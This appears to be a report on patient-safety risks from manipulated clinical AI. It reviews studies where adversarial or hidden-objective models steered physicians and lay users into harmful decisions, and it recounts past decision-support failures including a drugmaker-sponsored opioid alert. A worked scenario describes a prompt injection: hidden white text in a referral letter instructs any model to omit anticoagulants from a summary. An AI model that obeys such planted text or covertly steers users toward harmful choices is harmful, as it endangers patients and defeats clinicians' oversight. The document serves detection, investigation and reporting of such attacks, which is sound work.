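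Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 reported something unusual but had still made at least one harmful decision. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. If hospital staff reacted the same way, incident reports would hardly ever mention an attack, and most harmful decisions would lead to no report about the AI.

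People without medical training also tend not to notice manipulation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 participants made financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a weight-loss medication. Two of the three AI advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

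Barrit and colleagues' results may not apply to ordinary hospital work. The physicians worked on prepared cases from one specialised field. They had no patient to examine, and no one would be hurt if they were wrong, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

The model also had adversarial instructions throughout. An attacker would need a lot of control to do this, such as the ability to change the vendor's prompt or corrupt the model before the hospital installed it. The hidden line in the referral letter might change only one number in a summary, with no conversation afterwards. The 49% figure is therefore better evidence about a compromised treatment adviser than about a summariser that has processed one bad letter.

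### How much malice adds

The 47-point difference is between a harmful model and one that was steering physicians towards the right answer. A model without an attacker sometimes makes mistakes, so the difference doesn't show how much worse deliberate manipulation is than ordinary error. Several studies have tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice that isn't part of a sustained attempt to steer them.

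Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

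*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a nerve and muscle test that the physicians had never been given. A careful reader could have spotted that mistake without special knowledge of AI.

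Bihorac also describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure with systematically biased AI predictions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

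| Study | Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Barrit and colleagues | Adversarial model against aligned model | 83% to 25% at targeted decisions |
| Qazi and colleagues | Errors in three of six cases against none | 90.5% to 76.1% for the top diagnosis, over all six cases |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased AI against no AI | Down 11.3 percentage points |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | Wrong suggestions against correct ones | 82.3% to 45.5% |
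| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | Wrong suggestions against correct ones | 79.7% to 19.8% |

The Pakistani trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points understates the effect of each wrong suggestion because it covers all six cases, including three with correct advice. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy in those fell by about 37 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on those who used it may have been larger.

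The fall among inexperienced mammogram readers was about as large as the one in the adversarial experiment, although their AI only suggested a category and gave no argument for it. A wrong suggestion can therefore be very hard to resist even when nobody is trying to make it persuasive. The tasks differ too much to show whether sustained steering adds to the effect. A better test would expose physicians to both isolated errors and sustained steering at the same decision points.

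However, attackers can control how often the advice is wrong and which patients it affects. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 correct ones. This net benefit depended on the model being right most of the time. An attacker could make the model wrong much more often, or only when a mistake would be most dangerous.

Xu and colleagues found doctors much harder to mislead. They tested 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin disease, and wrong AI predictions had minimal impact on the physicians' final diagnoses. But only 11.5% of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct without AI, so there were few correct answers for wrong predictions to change. Medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more, though, which suggests that expertise helped.

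### What helps clinicians catch bad advice

Doctors are usually advised to reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues classed physicians as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians given written explanations from a language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI's answer first. But the order did not significantly affect final accuracy.

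Two other experiments found no clear benefit from having physicians judge first. *From Tool to Teammate* compared the two sequences in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. According to Bihorac, the physicians averaged 85% on reasoning when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment first didn't improve their overall accuracy.

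A recorded first judgment may still be useful because software can compare it with the final decision. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion whenever the AI significantly changes a clinician's initial assessment. This would work better for diagnoses than for summaries, because a doctor who hasn't read the referral letter has no first opinion about details such as the patient's warfarin dose.

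Showing sources is useful only if doctors can tell whether a source supports the claim. Chanda and colleagues propose that software indicate whether a passage proves the answer or only covers the same subject. A dose is easier to verify than a diagnosis because the software can display the dose next to the entry in the medication list. In Jabbour's study, by contrast, showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

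A second opinion from another AI is less independent if the AI has seen the doctor's conclusions. *From Tool to Teammate* reports an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges. When the AI had seen a physician's three diagnoses, its own answer included all of them in 48% of cases. When the AI answered first, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3%. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors' input can make leading models' decisions better or worse. A doctor who has accepted manipulated advice and mentions it to a second model may therefore be falsely reassured. It would be safer to give the second model only the patient's clinical findings.

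Wrong advice still affected the physicians in Pakistan after their training. They all took the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. In the mammogram study, experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it.

### Colleagues, pharmacists and time

Doctors can fairly object that these experiments leave out many of the safeguards patients have in practice. Chanda et al. told participants not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside resources. A hospital doctor can examine the patient, ask a specialist or wait for another test, and a pharmacist may stop an order for double the usual dose of warfarin.

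Some evidence from practice supports this objection. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a harmful recommendation.

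Clinicians also sometimes trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model was more accurate than most of them. Using it didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Doctors who ignore an AI are protected from its manipulated advice, but a hospital would have little reason to buy a tool its doctors ignored.

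Extra time and ordinary references don't solve the problem either. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the FDA for citing only a 2004 aerospace article to support its concern about automation bias in urgent decisions. The newer clinical studies support that concern and suggest that the bias extends well beyond emergencies. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and could use conventional diagnostic resources, but flawed suggestions still lowered their scores.

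Doctors can also see how patients respond over time, though they may not learn from it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were false, since in both groups 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. Although the physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and judged the drug more effective in the first group. On a real ward, the results of a treatment often take longer to appear and have several possible explanations.

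In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice said that they made the final decisions themselves, but that limited access to colleagues increased the risk of accepting an AI's suggestion without enough checking. Doctors may also have a legal reason to go along with the AI. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that those who disagree with it could face a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

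Additional checks work best when they use different information. Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist would each miss half of all manipulated recommendations. If their mistakes were independent, a quarter would get past both. If both relied on the same false summary, the figure could be close to half. A pharmacist with the patient's dispensing history can check a warfarin dose independently. But if manipulated advice persuades a doctor not to order a treatment, the pharmacist has no prescription to question.

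Hospitals buy summarisers because charts are long and doctors are short of time, so checking every statement against the chart also removes much of the reason for using one. A doctor who checks only a few statements may miss the false one. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

### Near miss or hazardous situation

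ISO 14971 defines a hazardous situation by exposure to a hazard, so the reliability of clinical review affects how a hospital or manufacturer should classify a manipulated output. If doctors rejected 99 of 100 harmful recommendations, it would be reasonable to treat a harmful recommendation on a doctor's screen as largely contained. If they act on about half, the patient is exposed as soon as the doctor starts using the recommendation to make a decision. A manipulated summary is less urgent if nobody has opened it or if it concerns a drug the patient will never receive.

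A wrong dose that a pharmacist intercepts is still a near miss, but it doesn't show that the safeguards work. At the rate in the adversarial experiment, doctors would make roughly one harmful decision for every one they avoided. The safety team should therefore look for other patients whose clinicians saw similar output and didn't question it.

The same evidence weakens a manufacturer's claim that a vulnerability is controlled because a clinician reviews every output. To show the FDA that this review works, a manufacturer could plant wrong doses in test summaries and count how many clinicians approve them. The result might be much better than 49%, especially if the screen shows each dose next to the medication list, but the manufacturer should have to measure it before relying on review as a safeguard.

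## Past failures of clinical decision support, accidental and deliberate

A manipulated recommendation that gets past one clinician can keep misleading others until someone notices a pattern. Older decision support, such as alerts and risk scores, gives the best evidence of how long that might take, because researchers and regulators have investigated its failures in detail. Most of these failures were accidental. Staff noticed some almost immediately, but others lasted for years. In the closest precedent for deliberate manipulation, an opioid maker paid for an alert that ran for about three years.

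### Silent alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had built its own record system, so the researchers could inspect the source code as well as the alert logs.

One alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients weren't due a reminder for a year, and after that the number of alerts fell too gradually to attract attention. One of the researchers found the fault by chance in February 2013, when he demonstrated the reminder and it did not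 appear for several test patients. Staff fixed it the next day. By then, the system had failed to show an estimated 9,774 alerts.

The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had also failed, for 850 days between 2009 and 2011. Someone, possibly meaning to edit a different rule, had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status but left the values blank. No child could meet a blank condition, so the alert stopped. It resumed after somebody removed the conditions. Nobody recorded either change. The system failed to issue about 176,700 alerts, although one child could account for several.

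The other two failures produced too many alerts, and users reported them almost immediately. One followed a software upgrade and generated about 859,000 extra alerts in a few days, including one suggesting a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other, an outside drug classification service stopped identifying any drugs as antiplatelets, a group that includes aspirin. For 19 days, the system recommended antiplatelets for heart patients who were already taking them, producing about 69,600 extra alerts.

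Doctors noticed nonsensical alerts but did not notice when alerts failed to appear. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by making a summariser omit an allergy rather than insert an absurd diagnosis.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the organisations, but ongoing testing had revealed them at only nine. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The survey went to a professional mailing list, so it can't give a national rate.

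At Brigham, the people using the software often knew about a malfunction when the hospital's patient safety leaders did not. A hospital that relies on its safety team to detect manipulation would first have to make sure that what users know reaches that team. Some hospitals have since become more systematic about managing alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes efforts to govern the growing number of alerts and notes that similar malfunctions tend to recur across organisations.

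### Wrong heart-risk scores in English general practice

The QRISK2 calculator estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. English GPs used it to help decide which patients to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The software company TPP built a copy into SystmOne, its record system for general practices.

The software filled in the calculator from a patient's record by translating diagnoses from one set of clinical codes to another. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that, according to TPP, the calculator lacked some codes before it became part of SystmOne, and translation errors made the problem worse. The error affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices. GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right score.

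*In full*, Geddes's letter from NHS England to the affected practices, reports that TPP identified the errors in April 2016 and that scores since 2009 may have been wrong. A wrong score is hard to spot because 9% looks as plausible as 11%, although they fall on either side of the 10% threshold then recommended for considering a statin.

The response after April 2016 was fairly quick, but there had been earlier signs. GP leaders said that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months (Pulse, *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*). The tool stayed available until May, when the UK device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), directed TPP to disable it. By 9 June, the MHRA (2016) had confirmed that the problem was fixed. It considered the overall risk to patients low.

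TPP called the error a "Clinical Safety Incident", the MHRA used its powers over the product, and NHS England organised a review of patients. The case shows that device regulation and patient safety work can operate together, but they may not detect a plausible error early, since this one lasted about seven years.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre and published the results in 2021.

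The sepsis prediction model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%), according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, published by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the study. It still sent alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. These figures imply that only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

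The model also had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65.

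Epic and the researchers partly disagreed about what to count as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

In this case, there was no malfunction for a nurse to report. A doctor who saw the model miss one patient couldn't tell whether it was unreliable or had made an isolated mistake. Researchers discovered its poor performance by comparing its scores with the outcomes of thousands of patients, and the public learned of it through a journal.

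In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
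| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis, with alerts set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, although most of its alerts would still be false at that setting. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. The study also excluded 10–30% of cases at each site because they developed within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

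Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Evidently, hospitals can keep using a tool after published evidence shows that it performs poorly, and they could also keep using a language model after researchers demonstrate an attack on it.

### IBM's Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments for individual patients. In 2018, 230 hospitals worldwide used it, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). STAT had seen slides that an IBM health executive presented to colleagues in mid-2017. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM specialists and customers had identified.

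One recommendation was to give bevacizumab to a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre that helped train the system, believed the recommendation came from testing and did not involve a real patient. The slides did not mention any harm to patients.

They blamed the training, in which one or two doctors per cancer type had taught the system with invented cases, 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. IBM executives had told customers that the advice was based on data from real patients.

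Doctors noticed bad recommendations from Watson, and some complained to IBM. But the company kept promoting the product, and the public learned about the slides from journalists. A vendor could also keep complaints about a language model's strange output to itself, so hospitals need another place to send them.

Disagreement with doctors was also a poor warning sign. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, found 26 studies of Watson, whose agreement with teams of cancer specialists ranged from 23% to 96%. Agreement was generally lower for advanced disease, for older patients and where recommended treatments were hard to get. With so much ordinary variation, a hospital might not have noticed if someone had deliberately biased the system towards one drug.

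### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors a free online record system and made money partly by selling alerts to drug companies. Tens of thousands of health care providers used the system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true, describes how Practice Fusion sold an alert to "Pharma Co. X", a maker of extended-release opioids. A separate charging document from the department identifies the buyer as Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin.

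Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013 and considered a tool to screen patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment. They dropped that idea in favour of an alert to increase sales. Doctors had become more cautious about opioids, and Practice Fusion offered its software as a way to "influence provider behavior". It proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids and patients on short-acting opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for Purdue.

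A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue. The company expected Purdue to earn back roughly six to eight times what it spent, but staff left this estimate out of the written proposal and planned to explain it in person. The proposal also included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project.

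Purdue's marketing staff then helped design the alert. In January 2016, its director of electronic marketing suggested adding a box for doctors to tick when they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, because this might prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment later. The finished alert told doctors to assess a patient's pain and listed treatments, including opioids, without explaining when each was appropriate.

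The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and spring 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). That is roughly 200,000 times a day. Doctors had little reason to suspect it, since assessing pain is good practice and opioids are a legitimate treatment for some patients. The companies had planned the alert without brand names, so it looked like neutral clinical advice.

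It isn't clear how many patients took opioids because of the alert. The U.S. Department of Justice's settlement announcement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, mentions "numerous prescriptions" after sponsored alerts but gives no count of prescriptions or injuries. The figure of 2,777 patients was a sales forecast.

Prosecutors eventually uncovered the scheme without Practice Fusion's help. Even after they demanded documents about the opioid maker, Practice Fusion didn't disclose what it had done and repeatedly told them it had found nothing troubling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020). Prosecutors began to investigate partly in secret after November 2018. In spring 2019, they told Practice Fusion they were ready to bring charges, and it promptly removed every alert that a drug company had paid for.

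### How prosecutors classified the alert

Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with taking kickbacks and conspiring to do so. The company agreed to pay $145 million, including about $26 million in criminal penalties, in return for a three-year deferral of prosecution. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, including some over 13 other sponsored alerts and false statements the company allegedly made to get its software certified. The total is therefore a poor measure of how seriously the government took the opioid alert alone.

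Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology* notes that the criminal case focused on payments between a drug company and a software vendor, whereas earlier cases concerned payments to health care providers. The law against kickbacks helps here because prosecutors can prove an illegal payment without proving that the alert injured a particular patient. They can also use subpoenas and covert methods, which a hospital safety team can't.

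The offence depends on a payment connected to goods or services that a federal health programme may fund, so it would not cover someone who hides an instruction in a referral letter out of malice and pays nobody. Other criminal laws might apply.

The government's announcement says that Practice Fusion must cooperate with investigators, publish documents about the scheme and report any kickbacks it discovers at other vendors. It does not mention a search for patients who might have been harmed. If the scheme had been classified as a patient safety issue, the investigation would have started with those patients. Practice Fusion's records could have helped identify people who began an extended-release opioid soon after an alert, and their doctors could have reviewed whether they still needed it. NHS England did something similar after the QRISK2 error, even though the MHRA considered the risk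 to patients low.

A safety classification probably wouldn't have exposed the scheme sooner. A doctor who saw the alert and prescribed an opioid for severe pain would have had no incident to report. Even if the patient had later become addicted, the doctor would have been more likely to blame the drug than the software.

A conventional security test would have found nothing wrong with the opioid alert, because authorised employees created it and it worked as they intended. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a 2022 legal analysis, divides malfunctions of decision support into clinical errors that the user interface encourages and errors in the system itself. The opioid alert fits neither category well.

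A good threat model would have covered insiders and sponsors as well as hackers. It would have specified who could change the wording of an alert, who could decide which patients triggered it, and whether anyone independent of the sales team had to approve the changes. The agreement with prosecutors includes a similar safeguard, requiring an independent organisation to approve any new sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it.

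The FDA's deadlines for warning customers and fixing vulnerabilities would have been less useful. They apply only to devices, and the alert might have been exempt as decision support that doctors could review independently. More importantly, they rely on the manufacturer to report the problem, and this manufacturer was part of the scheme. Outside investigators and public records are better safeguards against a dishonest vendor. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, has since announced that the collection of Practice Fusion documents is online.

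### How long the failures lasted

| Failure | Known scale | Duration | Who found it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing thyroid reminders, Brigham | About 9,800 alerts | Over 3 years | A researcher, by chance | Software demonstration |
| Missing lead-test reminders, Brigham | About 176,700 alerts | 850 days | Researchers, after it had ended | Review of alert counts |
| Extra alerts after an upgrade, Brigham | About 859,000 alerts | A few days | Users | User reports |
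| Extra antiplatelet alerts, Brigham | About 69,600 alerts | 19 days | Users | User reports |
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | 260,000–270,000 patients | About 7 years | The supplier | Supplier's notice to practices, then MHRA action |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | 1,709 missed cases at one medical centre | On the market for about 3 years before the study appeared | University researchers | Journal article |
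| Watson for Oncology | 230 hospitals; patients unknown | Unclear | Doctors and IBM staff | Complaints to IBM, then press reports |
| Practice Fusion | About 230 million alerts | About 3 years | Federal prosecutors | Criminal investigation |

Users quickly noticed the two failures that flooded them with inappropriate alerts. The failures that produced no alerts, or advice that looked plausible, generally lasted for years. None of the accounts attributes the discovery to a national incident-reporting system, which fits the evidence that hospitals miss much of the harm they cause. The table may make failures look easier to detect than they are, since it can include only those that somebody eventually found.

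### Failures of language models in care

A 2025 case shows how hard it can be to investigate a language model after a patient is harmed. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is toxic in large amounts and can cause psychosis.

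The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't establish how he had phrased his question or what it had told him. When they asked it themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. They recognised the bromide poisoning from his symptoms and laboratory tests, and learned about the chatbot only because he told them. Nothing suggests that anyone had manipulated ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose product, but the doctors would have had no way to tell if someone had.

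Utah's prescription pilot is a more encouraging example. The state required doctors to check the AI's work, so detection didn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious, and the doctors flagged 13 of its decisions over safety concerns. They will catch fewer problems as the required reviews decrease.

### Investigating a model instead of a rule

Investigators of the older failures could usually recover the rule and run it again. At Brigham, the manual log of rule changes had no entry for the faulty lead-test reminder, and a software fault had made the automatic log unreliable, so the team restored backup tapes from before and after the failure and found the two conditions added to the rule. After the QRISK2 error, TPP recalculated patients' scores with the corrected tool. Practices could then start with the patients at greatest risk, such as those who weren't taking a statin and whose score had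 risen above 20%.

A hospital could do this with a language model only if it had saved the evidence in time. In the referral case, once a clerk has replaced the doctored letter, a new summary will probably give the correct warfarin dose. Even with the original letter, the result could differ because many products add randomness to a model's choice of words, and the vendor may have updated the model. The hospital would therefore need to record the model's version and settings. If the vendor has withdrawn that version, the saved output may be the only evidence left.

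Repeating a test helps when the output varies. If a hidden instruction changes the dose in 20% of runs, a single test will miss it 80% of the time, but ten independent tests will all miss it only about 11% of the time. An investigator should therefore run the saved prompt many times before ruling out manipulation, and then run it without the suspicious text for comparison.

Counting outputs, as Wright and colleagues did, can also detect some attacks. They used each alert's normal pattern to estimate how often it should have appeared, then compared that with the actual count. A hospital could similarly track how often summaries include an allergy listed in the patient's chart. If it produced 300 summaries a day for patients with allergies, and a poisoned model began omitting the allergy from a fifth of them, the 60 daily omissions would be obvious on a graph. One doctored letter would add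 a single omission, indistinguishable from ordinary error.

Hospitals can also keep a set of invented patients and run them through the tool every day. The thyroid reminder failed on test patients, so a daily check could have revealed the problem years earlier. For a language model, the set should include letters with known hidden instructions, so that staff find out if an update makes the tool easier to manipulate.

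Practice Fusion's scheme would be easy to repeat with a language model. Drug companies allegedly helped choose the guidelines behind sponsored alerts, the patients who triggered them and sometimes the alerts' wording. A vendor could give a sponsor the same influence by changing the documents that a model searches and adding a sentence to its instructions. Inspectors could read both, as they could an alert's rule, if the vendor had to keep old versions and hand them over. If the vendor instead trained the sponsor's preference into the model, inspectors could not read it and would have to compare the model's recommendations across many patients.

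## One incident classified step by step

Suppose the hidden line in the referral letter makes the summariser leave out a drug instead of changing its dose. A clinic refers a 74-year-old woman to hospital with a chest infection. She also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and takes the anticoagulant apixaban twice a day. The letter's visible text lists apixaban, but a line of white type instructs any model that processes the file to omit anticoagulants. The hospital's summary lists all her drugs except apixaban.

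The admitting doctor writes the patient's drug orders from the summary. A pharmacist compares them with the dispensing history, sees that apixaban is missing and rings the doctor, who adds it before the patient misses a dose. At this point, the doctor and pharmacist both assume that the model made a mistake.

### Securing the evidence

Once the patient's orders are correct, the hospital should save the evidence. Patient.info's *How to handle a patient data breach* recommends a similar sequence for data breaches: secure the evidence, log the breach, notify the right people, then assess the risk to patients.

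Patient.info suggests taking screenshots, but a screenshot of this letter would show only what the doctor saw. A printed and rescanned copy would lose the hidden line too. The hospital should save:

- the letter file as it arrived, with its hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters it)
- the full prompt, including the vendor's instructions and any passages the software retrieved from a library
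- the model's version and settings
- the summary, and a record of who opened it and when
- the drug orders before and after the pharmacist's call

The vendor probably holds the prompt and the model details, so the hospital should ask for them the same day. The FDA warns that devices may not be able to detect attacks themselves and may rely on network monitoring, which here would show only a routine PDF. A hospital could use its contract to require the evidence-capture features the agency recommends.

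Someone in the IT department can extract the text from the original file and compare it with the visible page. This takes a few minutes and reveals the hidden line.

### Stopping the exposure

The hospital could quarantine the letter, stop the summariser from processing any outside documents, or switch it off. Quarantining one letter doesn't stop others like it. Switching off the tool removes the threat, but doctors who are used to summaries would have to search long charts under time pressure and might miss more than the attacker could hide.

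The FDA tells manufacturers that an interim control shouldn't introduce more risk than the original vulnerability. By that test, blocking outside documents looks like the best choice, as long as the hospital tells staff about it. Otherwise, a doctor who thought the summary still covered referral letters could miss the apixaban again, even without an attacker.

Someone should also phone the clinic, because if an attacker altered its letter template, every patient it refers is at risk. Its staff may not know about the hidden line, so the caller should follow Patient.info's advice to confirm facts and avoid speculation or blame.

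### Judging severity

Because the pharmacist caught the error, its severity rating would differ greatly between systems. An English hospital, which grades only actual harm, would record "no physical harm" and explain in free text how the pharmacist protected the patient. On the FDA's scale, the manufacturer would rate the vulnerability critical or catastrophic, because a patient who goes without apixaban can have a disabling or fatal stroke.

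Both ratings are correct, and the safety team needs both. The first shows that the patient needs no extra treatment, and the second shows that the investigation can't wait for the next monthly meeting.

### Looking for other patients

The hospital can search its stored letters for text that is in the file but not on the visible page. Many scanned PDFs contain an invisible copy of their own text to make them searchable, so the search should flag only hidden text that doesn't match the page. It should start with letters from the same clinic.

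A second search would compare recent summaries with patients' medication lists and flag any summary that omits a listed anticoagulant. This would also find omissions that the model made without an attack, and the patients affected by those need help just as much.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers check whether a problem in one device affects their other products, including those still in development. For example, a discharge-letter tool built on the same software might follow the same hidden instruction.

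If the hospital is in England, staff can enter details for up to ten patients per incident on NHS England's national form. If they find more than ten affected patients, they need to enter only the one with the worst harm and can describe the others in free text, so an analyst who counted only the structured entries could see just one patient.

### Who must be told

The tables below assume that the summariser is legally a medical device and that only this patient was exposed. The US rules on device reports are in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

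**US hospital**

| Regime | What it calls the event | Report required? | By whom, to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital incident system and patient safety organisation (PSO) | Near miss | Not under federal law; hospital policy may require an internal report | Pharmacist to safety team, which may tell its PSO | None |
| Part 803, hospital's duty | Malfunction without injury | No | Hospital may tell the FDA and the manufacturer | None |
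| Part 803, manufacturer's duty | Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurs | Yes | Manufacturer to FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent |
| Part 806 and the FDA's 2016 guidance | Vulnerability with uncontrolled risk | Yes, unless the manufacturer meets the FDA's four conditions | Manufacturer to FDA; also to customers under the guidance | 10 working days from starting the correction; under the conditions, 30 days to warn customers and 60 to distribute a fix |
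| HIPAA | Security incident, but not a breach unless patient data leaked | Probably not | Hospital to patients and the health department, if there was a breach | 60 days to tell patients |

A hospital with no duty to report the missing apixaban can still start a mandatory process with a 30-day limit by phoning the manufacturer. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in a device's safety or performance, among other qualities. Manufacturers must evaluate each complaint to see whether they have to report it.

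Stronger rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, according to MHRA's *Medical devices*. They cut the time manufacturers have to report serious incidents from 30 days to 15, according to GS1 UK's *New MHRA post-market surveillance regulations*. Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance on medical device surveillance regulation* (2025) describes the shorter deadlines of two and ten days.

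Under MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, manufacturers must report an incident, even a near miss, if a recurrence might lead to death or serious deterioration in health. If in doubt, they should report it.

*The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, a guide from the Department of Health and Social Care, also requires English hospitals, as operators of essential services, to report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of those services. The reporting thresholds include any excess death or casualty, and more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm.

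**English hospital**

| Regime | What it calls the event | Report required? | By whom, to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) | Patient safety incident with no physical harm | Strongly encouraged; mandatory only in some circumstances | Hospital to NHS England | None |
| Device rules, hospital's part | Adverse incident | No, but encouraged | Hospital to MHRA and manufacturer | None |
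| Device rules, manufacturer's duty | Serious incident | Yes | Manufacturer to MHRA | 15 days; 10 or 2 in the gravest cases |
| DCB0160 safety standard | Hazard | No outside report; the hospital should update its hazard log | Clinical safety officer | None |
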